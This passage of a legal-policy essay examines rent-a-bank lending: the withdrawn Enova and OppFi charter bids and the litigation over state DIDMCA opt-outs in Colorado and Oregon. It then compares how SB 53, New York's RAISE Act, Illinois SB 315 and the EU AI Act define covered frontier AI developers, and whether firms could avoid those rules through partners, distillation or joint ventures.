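The deal needed approval from the Fed and the OCC, so the federal government could stop or change it before any lending began. The attorneys general asked the Fed for a public hearing and a commitment that Enova would not sell its high-cost loans where they were illegal. They also cited the regulators' 2020 lending principles, under which a high share of borrowers in a responsible small-loan programme repay as agreed. They said Enova's annual losses exceeded 50%.

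Enova withdrew its applications on 14 September 2026, calling the process "susceptible to political pressure and outside advocacy", according to PYMNTS's *Enova Scraps Grasshopper Bank Acquisition After Pressure From State AGs* (2026). Kline (2026) reported in *Why nonbank lender Enova pulled the plug on buying a bank* that Enova also complained that regulators had no clear standards for nonbank applicants. OppFi withdrew its own applications seven weeks later.

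The withdrawals kept both companies out of the national banking system for now, but neither the Fed nor the OCC issued a decision that a later applicant would have to overcome. The public knows little about the regulators' concerns. The advocacy group Fair Finance Watch is suing the Fed for eight withheld pages of its questions to Enova, according to Rouzer. The Center for Responsible Lending now wants the regulators to state openly that high-cost lenders cannot use a national charter to override state rate caps. Enova also wanted a clear standard, presumably one it could meet. Both companies can still lend through state-chartered banks, as they did before they applied.

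## State opt-outs and the question of where a loan is made

A state can also apply its interest cap to the bank itself. Section 525 of the 1980 banking act (DIDMCA) lets a state opt out of section 27, under which insured state banks export their home states' rates. To opt out, the state must pass a law declaring that it does not want section 27 to apply "with respect to loans made in such State". After a valid opt-out, the state's cap binds both the bank and its partner, whichever is the true lender. On the $1,000 loan at 160%, a borrower in a state with a 36% cap would then owe no more than $206 in interest, even if FinWise were the true lender.

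Judges disagree about how far an opt-out reaches. If a Utah bank lends online to someone in Denver, the loan could be "made" in Utah, in Colorado or in both, and the statute does not define the word. Colorado's opt-out protects the Denver borrower only if the loan counts as made in Colorado.

State opt-outs don't apply to national banks, because their right to export rates comes from section 85 of the National Bank Act, which has no opt-out clause. This gap matters little for now because, according to NCLC, most high-cost rent-a-bank lending goes through state banks. But opt-outs give high-cost lenders another reason to want a national charter, which both OppFi and Enova have tried to buy.

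### Who has opted out

Seven states and Puerto Rico opted out soon after 1980, according to the Tenth Circuit's *National Association of Industrial Bankers v. Weiser* (2025), the first appeals court decision on the clause's reach. Six of the states, including Colorado, later repealed their opt-outs, leaving only Iowa and Puerto Rico. Colorado opted out again in 2023, effective July 2024, in response to the growth of rent-a-bank lending. Oregon followed in April 2026, and Rhode Island was considering a similar law that spring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *En Banc Tenth Circuit to Consider Scope of DIDMCA Opt-Out Provision* (2026).

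Iowa has enforced its opt-out against a bank from another state. In December 2022, Transportation Alliance Bank of Utah agreed either to stop lending in Iowa or to follow Iowa law. Because the bank settled, no court had to decide whether the opt-out covered it. Elliehausen and Hannon found that bank partnerships made up a smaller share of mailed loan offers in Iowa, which also suggests that lenders took the opt-out seriously.

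### The Colorado case

Three trade associations with state-bank members sued Colorado before its new opt-out took effect. In 2024 a federal trial judge issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing its caps against the associations' members when they lend from outside the state. He relied on everyday speech, in which the lender, not the borrower, "makes" a loan.

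The two readings give different results for only one kind of loan, but it is the kind that rent-a-bank lenders use.

| Loan | If a loan is made where either party is | If a loan is made where the bank is |
|---|---|---|
| Utah state bank to a Coloradan | Colorado's cap applies | Utah's law applies |
| Colorado state bank to a Coloradan | Colorado's cap applies | Colorado's cap applies |
| Colorado state bank to a New Yorker | The bank cannot export Colorado's rate | The bank cannot export Colorado's rate |
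| National bank in Utah to a Coloradan | Utah's law applies | Utah's law applies |

In November 2025 a panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and several neighbouring states, reversed the trial judge's ruling by 2 to 1. Judge Phillips, writing for the majority, said the trial judge had wrongly treated "made" as "make". He read "made" in the phrase "loans made in such State" as describing a finished loan. A 1979 legal dictionary defined "made" as "executed" and a loan as money that one party delivers and another receives. He concluded that an executed loan needs both a lender and a borrower, and is made in a state if either of them is there.

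Phillips also compared the clause with section 27, which refers to the state "where the bank is located". Congress could have referred to the bank's location in the opt-out but did not.

Phillips's other textual argument relied on a condition in section 27, under which the federal rate displaces state law only when it is higher than the rate the bank could charge "in the absence of this subsection". If the borrower's state allows a higher rate than the bank's home state, the bank may therefore be able to use the borrower's state law. He thought it absurd that a bank could rely on that law when it allowed a higher rate but ignore it when it set a lower one, even after the borrower's state had opted out. The banks could reply that section 27 is designed to give them the highest available rate, which answers his objection for most states but not for one that has opted out of section 27.

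Judge Veronica Rossman dissented. Section 27 exists to let state banks compete equally with national banks, and she argued that the opt-out should serve the same purpose. On the majority's reading, a Utah state bank would have to obey Colorado's cap while a national bank in Utah could ignore it. She added that the 1970s statutes on which Congress modelled the opt-out dealt with lending within a state. The majority drew the opposite conclusion from those statutes, which let states restore their own caps in full.

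The opt-out weakens the parity argument because it treats banks unequally under either reading of where a loan is made. If only the bank's location counts, Colorado's state banks lose their federal right while national banks and Utah state banks keep it.

The narrow reading also gives a state little reason to opt out today. Section 27's alternative to the home-state rate is one percentage point above a Federal Reserve lending rate. That Fed rate reached 13% in February 1980, so a state that wanted to hold its own banks to a lower cap had a reason to opt out. According to NCLC, the Fed's rate is now about 4%, which makes the alternative about 5%, far below the usual caps on consumer loans. A state that opted out now would mostly put its own banks at a disadvantage when they lend in other states. This supports Colorado's view of what a useful opt-out would be, but it doesn't settle what Congress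 meant in 1980, when opting out served a purpose even under the narrow reading.

The panel's decision never took effect. On 2 April 2026 the full Tenth Circuit agreed to rehear the case "en banc", before all its available judges, and cancelled the panel's judgment, so the injunction still protects the banks. In its order, *National Association of Industrial Bankers v. Weiser* (2026), the court asked the parties six questions, the last two being whether the phrase is ambiguous and whether a presumption against preemption applies. Under that presumption, judges read an unclear federal law in the way that displaces less state law. If the answer to both questions is yes, Colorado should win even without the better textual argument.

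At the hearing on 18 August, the judges were sceptical of Colorado's position, according to Berry (2026), *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps*. Law360's *10th Circ. Revisits Banks' Challenge To Colo. Opt-Out Law* reports that they pressed the lawyers on whether the state's law was practical and on the history of the federal act. The court had not ruled by early December 2026. In the spring, American Banker's *Appeals court vacates Colorado 'rent-a-bank' ban on rates* had predicted a decision in the first half of 2027.

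### The FDIC changes sides

The FDIC, which supervises over 2,700 state banks, first supported Colorado in the trial court and on appeal. It later withdrew its appeal brief and, on 4 June 2026, filed a new one supporting the banks.

The FDIC explains the reversal in a footnote to its new brief, *Brief of Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as Amicus Curiae* (2026), saying it had concluded that its earlier brief "did not reflect the best reading of the statute" and departed from the agency's historical approach. It now argues that a bank makes a loan where it approves the loan, communicates the approval and pays out the money. The agency already used these three steps to decide which state's rate a bank with branches in several states may export. FinWise does all three in OppFi's programme, so a loan to a Coloradan would count as made in Utah as long as FinWise did that work there.

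The FDIC's position has been less consistent than the brief suggests. In 1983 the agency told a state bank that it could use its home state's rate when lending to people in opt-out states, and it took the same position in court in 1992. But in a 1988 letter, one of its lawyers concluded that neither the bank's location nor the borrower's necessarily settles the matter. The FDIC uses the letter against Colorado, but the letter also counts against any rule based only on the bank's location. Former FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg and former board member Richard Cordray filed a brief in July asking the court to adopt the panel's reading, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Former FDIC Board Members Gruenberg and Cordray File Amicus Brief Supporting Colorado* (2026). After *Loper Bright* the judges owe the agency no deference, and its change of position is another reason for them to decide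 for themselves.

The FDIC's strongest argument is that Colorado's reading would let a Colorado statute override other states' choices, such as Utah's choice not to opt out, for banks in those states. Colorado can answer that exportation already overrides its own choice for its own residents. When a bank in one state lends to a borrower in another, only one state's choice can apply, so respect for the states does not by itself favour either side.

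The reading based on where the bank operates is also easier for a lender to get around. A bank decides where its staff approve loans and send out money, and a nonbank can choose a partner bank in whichever state suits it, but neither can move its customers out of Colorado.

### How far Oregon's cap may reach

Oregon's opt-out law, House Bill 4116, took effect on 5 June 2026. It caps interest at 36% on consumer finance loans of $50,000 or less, according to PYMNTS's *Trade Groups Sue Oregon Over Law That Could Reshape Interstate Lending* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Files Supplemental En Banc Brief Defending Its Interpretation* (2026) reports that three trade associations sued ten days later, two of which were also plaintiffs in the Colorado case. They relied on preemption and on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts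 have long inferred from the clause that states may not discriminate against that trade or regulate business that takes place wholly outside their borders.

The leading recent case on this limit is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it controls what people do outside the state, since many ordinary state laws have that effect. Older cases that seemed to support the producers had struck down laws designed to favour local businesses, which California's law was not. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion distinguished laws that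 directly regulate transactions outside the state between people with no connection to it. The justices all rejected the near-automatic rule but divided 5 to 4 over whether to dismiss the case. Four would have let the producers try to prove that the law's burden on interstate trade outweighed its benefits.

A cap on loans to people at home in Oregon is similar to California's rule in *Ross*. A Utah bank may charge any rate it likes in Utah, but it has to meet Oregon's terms to lend to people there. The Tenth Circuit had allowed this kind of regulation for nonbanks well before that decision. In 1978 it let Oklahoma apply its interest limits to an out-of-state lender's loans to Oklahomans, and in *Quik Payday v. Stork* (2008) it let Kansas apply its consumer lending law to similar loans to Kansans.

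Section 1(3)(b) of House Bill 4116 went further. It applied the cap even when an Oregonian had travelled to another state and negotiated and signed the loan there, as long as the later payments went through an Oregon bank account. On 3 December 2026, Judge Ann Aiken of the federal court in Oregon found that this clause regulated business conducted wholly outside the state. She severed it and left the rest of the law in force (Megaw, 2026, *Judge Lets Oregon Keep Enforcing Its 36% Loan Interest Cap*).

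Oregon was connected to these loans through the borrower's home and bank account, but the borrower had already agreed to the price and signed the contract elsewhere. A later payment from Oregon is a weak basis for changing either. A federal appeals court in Chicago reached a similar result in *Midwest Title Loans v. Mills* (2010), when Indiana tried to regulate loans that its residents had driven to Illinois to get. The severed clause probably matters little to the cap in practice, since few people will leave the state for a loan they can apply for online.

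It is harder to determine where a loan is made when the borrower signs online rather than in person. In *Marquette*, Justice Brennan said that borrowing by mail merely saves the borrower a trip. If the same is true of online loans, Oregon's power over them looks doubtful, because it cannot cap a loan that a resident travels to another state to sign. But Brennan was deciding where a national bank is "located" under a statute with no opt-out, and *Quik Payday* accepted that a state may protect residents who borrow over the internet without leaving home.

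Aiken did not decide whether Oregon's opt-out covers loans from out-of-state banks. She acknowledged serious legal questions about federal banking law, but found that the balance of hardships and the public interest did not justify blocking the cap while the case continues. The Colorado trial judge had given the same kind of harm more weight, finding that losing revenue, customers and goodwill would irreparably injure the banks. So in December 2026 Oregon may enforce its cap against out-of-state banks, while Colorado, which relies on the same federal clause, may not enforce its cap against members of the associations that sued. A Tenth Circuit ruling for the banks would not bind Oregon, which is in the Ninth Circuit, and conflicting appeals court decisions would make Supreme Court review more likely.

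### One national rule or state control

Congress could end the dispute by rewriting the clause. The American Lending Fairness Act of 2026, introduced as S. 3889 in the Senate and H.R. 7866 in the House, would repeal section 525 and let a state opt out only for loans by banks it charters. The banks say the law already means something close to this. If the bill passed, Colorado and Oregon could no longer use an opt-out against a Utah bank. Laws such as Illinois's, which define who the lender is, do not depend on section 525 and would remain.

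Brenner (2026) argues in *'For Heaven's sake, stop it'*, an American Banker opinion article, that Congress meant the 1980 act to create national rules for interstate lending. The practical case for such rules is strongest for ordinary lenders. Without them, a state bank that lends nationally would have to track which states had opted out and adjust its prices, while a national bank could use one price everywhere. Some banks might stop lending in opt-out states, including to people whose rates would have been only slightly above the state's cap.

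The present system does not set a single national price limit, however. Each bank carries its home state's limit, and high-cost lenders look for partners in states that have none. Oregon has a cap, but what a Utah bank may charge Oregon borrowers depends on Utah law, which is made by legislators Oregon voters cannot replace. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, led 18 attorneys general in urging the House to reject the bill, which he called "a massive loophole" for lenders, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Leads Coalition Urging Congress to Reject Giveaway to Predatory Lenders* (2026). But Utah led 20 states in supporting the banks' request for a rehearing in the Colorado case, as the case history in Law360's *National Association of Industrial Bankers, et al v. Weiser, et al* shows.

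A federal cap on all lenders, such as the 36% that Senator Reed has proposed, would give both sides part of what they want. Banks would face the same limit everywhere, and high-cost lenders could not escape it by choosing a bank in Utah. President Trump proposed limits on credit card rates in January 2026, and several members of Congress introduced bills to impose them, but in May the Congressional Research Service was unsure whether federal limits would gain support. A national cap would threaten OppFi and similar lenders much more than a few state opt-outs would.

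## What brings an AI company under frontier AI rules

An AI developer could gain from a partner, as OppFi does from FinWise, only if the partner faced lighter rules under some law. Whether it would depends on how each law defines the companies it covers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

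Most definitions in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) reappear almost word for word in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU AI Act uses a lower computing threshold than these state laws and has no revenue test.

| Law | Computing used in training | Who has the fullest duties | Maximum penalty |
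|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Same | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 | Same | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Over 10^23 as a guide to what counts as general-purpose, and over 10^25 for a presumption of "systemic risk" | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

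### Duties and penalties

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon.

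A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and comply with it. In its transparency reports, it must summarise the risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

New York and Illinois shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Both also require large developers to pay a share of the regulator's costs and to file a disclosure statement, which for a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the rest of the state's reporting rules.

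In the EU, a provider of any general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher fines that Yew and colleagues cite, up to 7% of global revenue, apply to practices the act bans outright. The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

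These penalties give a company less reason to restructure in the United States than in Europe. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million in California, while a 3% European fine would be $300 million. Complying may also take little extra work, since the California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Because a developer writes its own framework, it could reduce its obligations more easily by promising less than by finding a partner. In lending, the partnership brought in an extra $853 on each $1,000 loan.

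### Computing power

SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping a run just below it and calling the rest of the training fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

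None of the three laws mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. It is usually a new model rather than a modified version of the larger one, so the larger model's training probably doesn't count towards the smaller model's computing total. New York's original bill, S6953-B, did cover models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the rewritten law dropped that clause.

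A frontier developer could therefore release a distilled model below the threshold without a transparency report, as Yew and colleagues suggested could happen in Europe. The developer would still have every duty attached to its larger model, including reporting incidents that involve the larger model.

Staying under the European compute thresholds is a less reliable way to avoid regulation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with less than 10^23 operations still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, while a model that only transcribes speech does not, even at 10^24. The Commission may also use other criteria to designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, so a company that distilled a very capable model using just under that much compute could still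 face the full set of duties. The guidelines are not binding on providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The gap in coverage for models below a computing threshold has little in common with a bank charter, because the gap depends on the model itself, while the charter belongs to the lender's partner.

### Revenue and affiliates

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less still has the basic duties, but the penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides a safety incident breaks SB 53 but faces no civil penalty under the act. Its employees can still sue over retaliation for raising safety concerns.

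The revenue test uses a developer's revenue from the "preceding calendar year", so a developer whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

All three states add in affiliates' revenue. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. A new subsidiary with no revenue of its own therefore counts as large if its parent earns $600 million. But none of the laws defines control. The law firm Steptoe reads "affiliates" as potentially including major investors. Owning shares is not control in itself, so whether a particular investor is an affiliate would depend on its voting rights and vetoes, and perhaps on how much the developer relied on its money.

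The revenue test also treats a lab that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing as small. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", yet such a lab might be at the frontier. New York's original law used a definition based on computing, which would have been more likely to cover the lab. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment substituted the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. California may revisit its definition, because its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it to cover "well-resourced frontier developers".

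Small-company status is the gap in these laws most like a bank charter, because it belongs to a company and a larger firm could look for a partner that has it. But the partner would have to train the model itself, and its small size would exempt it only from the laws' most extensive duties.

### Who trained the model

California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The word "initiated" covers a company that has started a training run but not finished it, and probably one that hires a contractor to do the training. But the person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing on the model to exceed the threshold.

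That condition may leave a gap when two companies train the same model in turn. Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to company B, an unrelated firm, which uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither company has used enough computing to be its frontier developer. California could answer that the count includes the original run, whoever paid for it, and that the legislature told courts to construe the act liberally. The condition has a sensible purpose, since without it a company that made a small adjustment to someone else's frontier model might take on all the duties of having built it.

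New York reduces the problem by defining "person" to include a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B had planned the two stages together, the state could treat them as a single developer. SB 53 does not define "person". Illinois uses New York's definition and also drops the condition about how much computing the person used. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using enough computing. Illinois would probably cover B, and might even cover a company that made only small changes to a frontier model.

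An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt directly with later developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

In the EU, a provider may develop a model itself or have another company develop it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In the example, the limit is 2 × 10^25 operations, so B would be a provider. B would not have been a provider if it had used 1.9 × 10^25 operations, although that is almost twice the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk in a new model.

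If B neither knew nor could estimate how much computing A had used, the limit would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to the law firm Freshfields. Not knowing A's figure would therefore make B more likely to be covered. When a consortium of companies develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

The one-third rule does not help the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that all later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model. A could not hire B to fine-tune A's model and then treat the result as a new model with separate duties. When B modifies the model on its own account and passes the one-third limit, B's duties cover only the modification.

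The original developer also keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. A 2026 amendment gives the AI Office sole oversight when related companies make the model and the system built on it, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Splitting the model and the system between sister companies would therefore not change the regulator.

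Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than to general-purpose models. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, though it may still have to cooperate with the new provider. A company that puts its name on a high-risk system therefore takes on duties, whereas in lending a bank's name on the note can remove the limit on interest.

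A company that just uses a model has none of the developer's duties under the state laws and far fewer duties than a provider under the EU act. This too is only a gap in coverage, since it protects the company using the model while the company that trained the model remains responsible for it.

### Open models and research

None of the state laws exempts open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Making a frontier model available to others for "use, modification, copying" counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report.

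The EU act exempts providers of open-source models from the duty to document them for regulators and downstream companies, but not from the copyright duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. According to PPC Land, a provider also loses it by making money from the model, for instance by charging for commercial use or by collecting users' personal data for reasons other than security. The exemption is therefore of little use to a commercial partner.

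Under the state laws, sharing a model with another party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can give outside testers early access without publishing a report. Since this exception depends on the arrangement's main purpose, a commercial release shouldn't qualify just because the developer calls it an evaluation. The developer still has its other duties, because it became a frontier developer when it began training.

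The EU act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" until a provider places them on the market.

New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities while they carry out academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Of the exemptions, this one most resembles a bank's because it depends on an institution's formal status. A developer that had a university train a model on its behalf might still be covered by the law, since the exemption applies only to academic research and the developer could still count as having initiated the training. Illinois and California have no such exemption.

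### Privileges that override other law

Unlike a bank's federal right to export its home state's interest rate, the AI exemptions don't override other law. A startup with $300 million in revenue is still subject to the EU AI Act, to liability for the harm it causes, and to any stricter law a state passes next year. Unless Congress displaces state AI laws, a state legislature can close a gap by changing a definition.

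New York's frontier AI law changed quickly. The governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that legislators introduced its replacement early the next month. The replacement narrowed the law's coverage.

Some provisions come closer to a privilege. SB 53, for example, does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal agency and a frontier developer. A developer can therefore escape a state duty through an agreement, as OppFi does, but only with a federal agency and only to the extent of the conflict. A contract requiring secrecy about a military model might excuse the developer from publishing certain details, but the developer's other models and duties would be unaffected.

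The state laws also let a developer meet some duties by following a designated federal standard. In California and New York, this option applies to incident reporting, and the federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends the option to its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits. This resembles a bank charter, which replaces state rules with federal supervision. But the AI laws accept only a federal standard with similar requirements, whereas Congress let Utah banks lend in Illinois without requiring Utah to cap interest.

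A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create something much more like a charter. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. Only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing would qualify. Companies would then have a reason to be classed as frontier developers, and a smaller firm might want to partner with one so that the protected company was responsible for the model.

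### Regulating companies or regulating models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier rules should apply to companies, chosen by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development, instead of to models chosen by training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now gain a lot from techniques used after the main training run. Rules about individual models can also miss the many risks that come from a company's conduct, including how it protects unreleased models and uses them internally.

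The European Commission's case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. A compute threshold also covers a dangerous model from a small company, which a test of revenue or spending would miss. The California legislature acknowledged the weakness of such a test when it wrote that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation might then be needed.

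The drawback of a rule based only on models is that it may cover more and more small developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 operations at only a handful in 2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Legislators could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but they would have to keep doing so.

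Levitin blames arbitrage in lending on rules that assume one company handles the whole transaction, which gives some reason to distrust rules based on companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would work best while the same company trains, runs and sells a model. If several companies divided those jobs, each might spend too little to be covered. Combining affiliates' spending would help only if the companies were under common control.

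A developer can avoid a model-based rule, such as a compute threshold, by distilling its model, and a company-based rule, such as a spending or revenue test, by working through a smaller, independent company. The fullest duties in the state laws apply only to developers that meet both tests, so a developer can escape them by avoiding either one. A law that applied those duties to any company meeting either test would be harder to avoid, because a rich company would still be covered if it distilled its model, and a large model would still be covered if a small partner developed it. Such a law would also cover rich companies that train only modest models, unless legislators added a minimum level of AI spending.

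## Routing AI development and deployment through partners

A frontier AI developer would look for a partner that falls outside a law's definitions, because it has no equivalent of OppFi's Utah bank to work through. Under SB 53, that partner would be a company with revenue of $500 million or less. The EU has no revenue test for model providers, so a partner there could relieve the developer of its obligations only by becoming the provider itself.

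### A small company trains, and a large one pays and sells

Suppose Company S, with revenue of $80 million, trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Company L, with revenue of $40 billion, pays for the computing, holds 40% of S without voting control, and has the exclusive right to sell the model. L trains no frontier models of its own. Like OppFi, L supplies the money, finds the customers and takes much of the profit. But S does far more than FinWise, because S builds the product.

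Under California's SB 53, S is a frontier developer because it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Handing the model to L counts as deployment under the law's definition, so S must then publish a transparency report. S must also meet the law's other basic duties, such as reporting safety incidents.

However, S's own revenue is too low to make it a large frontier developer, and L is not its affiliate unless L controls it. S therefore does not have to publish a safety framework, and it faces no civil penalty under the act if it breaks its basic duties.

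L probably has no duties, because it neither trained the model nor initiated the training. If S planned the model before seeking funding, L is an investor and a customer, even though it paid for every operation. A company with $40 billion in revenue would be selling a frontier model for which nobody owes California's fullest duties.

In Europe, either S or L owes the full duties, because the model is 20 times over the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then markets it is the provider. If S develops the model on its own account and supplies it to L in the EU, S is the provider. L's funding and exclusive sales right suggest that S is working for L, but they could draft their contracts to suggest the opposite.

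L has a financial reason to prefer that S be the provider. The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.2 billion for L. For S, 3% would be only $2.4 million, so the alternative limit of €15 million would apply unless the Commission also counted L's turnover. But the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and L would then lose its European sales whichever company was the provider.

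### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the table changes one fact and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| L gains a majority of S's votes | S becomes a large frontier developer, because the two companies' combined revenue is $40.08 billion | Same duties |
| L commissions the model and directs the training | L is probably a large frontier developer, and S keeps its basic duties | L is the provider if it markets the model under its own name |
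| L pays S a $450 million fee, and S buys the computing | S's revenue rises to $530 million, so it counts as large the next calendar year | Same duties |
| S uses only 9 × 10^25 operations | Neither company has duties | The full duties still apply |
| L fine-tunes the finished model with 7 × 10^25 operations | L has no duties on a literal reading | L becomes the provider of the modified model, because it has used more than a third of S's computing |
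| L uses the model only inside its own business | S publishes its report, but nobody has to report on L's internal use | The model still counts as on the market if L needs it to provide a service to others |

Unlike the $450 million fee, money that L spends on S's shares is not revenue for S, and a bill that L pays directly to a cloud company probably isn't either. L can therefore fund the same training run in a way that keeps S small.

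S will find it harder to stay below the threshold if the model sells well. If S receives 20% of what L earns from the model, S's revenue passes $500 million once L's annual sales exceed $2.1 billion, and S counts as large from the following January. S could accept a smaller percentage, but a company that gives up most of the value of its only product begins to look as if its customer controls it.

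Whether L controls S is the most disputable fact in the example because SB 53 does not define control. A court that counted votes would find that L lacks control, but a court could instead consider that L can stop S's next model by withholding the money and that S has no other way to sell the current one. A regulator might not know about the relationship. New York requires a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but S is not large, so it would not have to disclose its owners.

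California may soon reconsider its definitions. The California Department of Technology must submit its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether people outside a company can verify that a definition covers it. Outsiders can verify revenue fairly well, but not control through private contracts, which the affiliate rule depends on.

A definition based on spending might not have covered the arrangement either. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE bill defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. In the example, S did the training and L did the spending, so each could have said that it met only one of the two conditions.

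### Other ways to divide the work

Two large companies could set up a joint venture, with each holding 45% and employees holding the rest. The venture would train the model and owe only the basic duties, because neither parent would have a majority. But each parent would have to share the model with a rival and get that rival's agreement on most decisions. The structure is also open to legal challenge, since California could argue that parents who vote together control the venture, and New York's law treats people "acting in concert" as one person. In Europe, the venture or its coordinator would be the provider.

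*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a definition for regulators to use when counting compute, which treats several legal entities "in formal partnership" as one developer. That would cover the joint venture, but S and L could say they have no formal partnership, only a share purchase and a sales contract. The definition also does not specify whose revenue to count.

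A developer could instead let a partner distil its large model into one below California's computing threshold and release that model as the partner's own. But giving the partner access to the large model is deployment, so the developer would still have to report on it. It might avoid the report by selling the partner only a set of the model's answers, since no third party would then use the model. It would still have its other duties for the large model, and it would have helped create a competitor, which would be stronger the better the distillation worked.

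In the EU, the partner would also have to be independent of the developer, because training done on the developer's behalf counts as the developer's own. If the partner fine-tunes the model through the developer's online service and the developer keeps the weights, the European Commission's guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine which company made the modification.

Selling through a cloud company or another reseller shifts very little legal responsibility. The company that trained the model remains the frontier developer in the United States and normally remains the provider in Europe, even if the first European customer gets the model from someone else's cloud. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a reseller that builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway becomes the provider. The reseller would then have to evaluate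 and document a model it did not train, which it could hardly do without the developer's help. Giving that help would make the developer's exclusion of the EU less credible.

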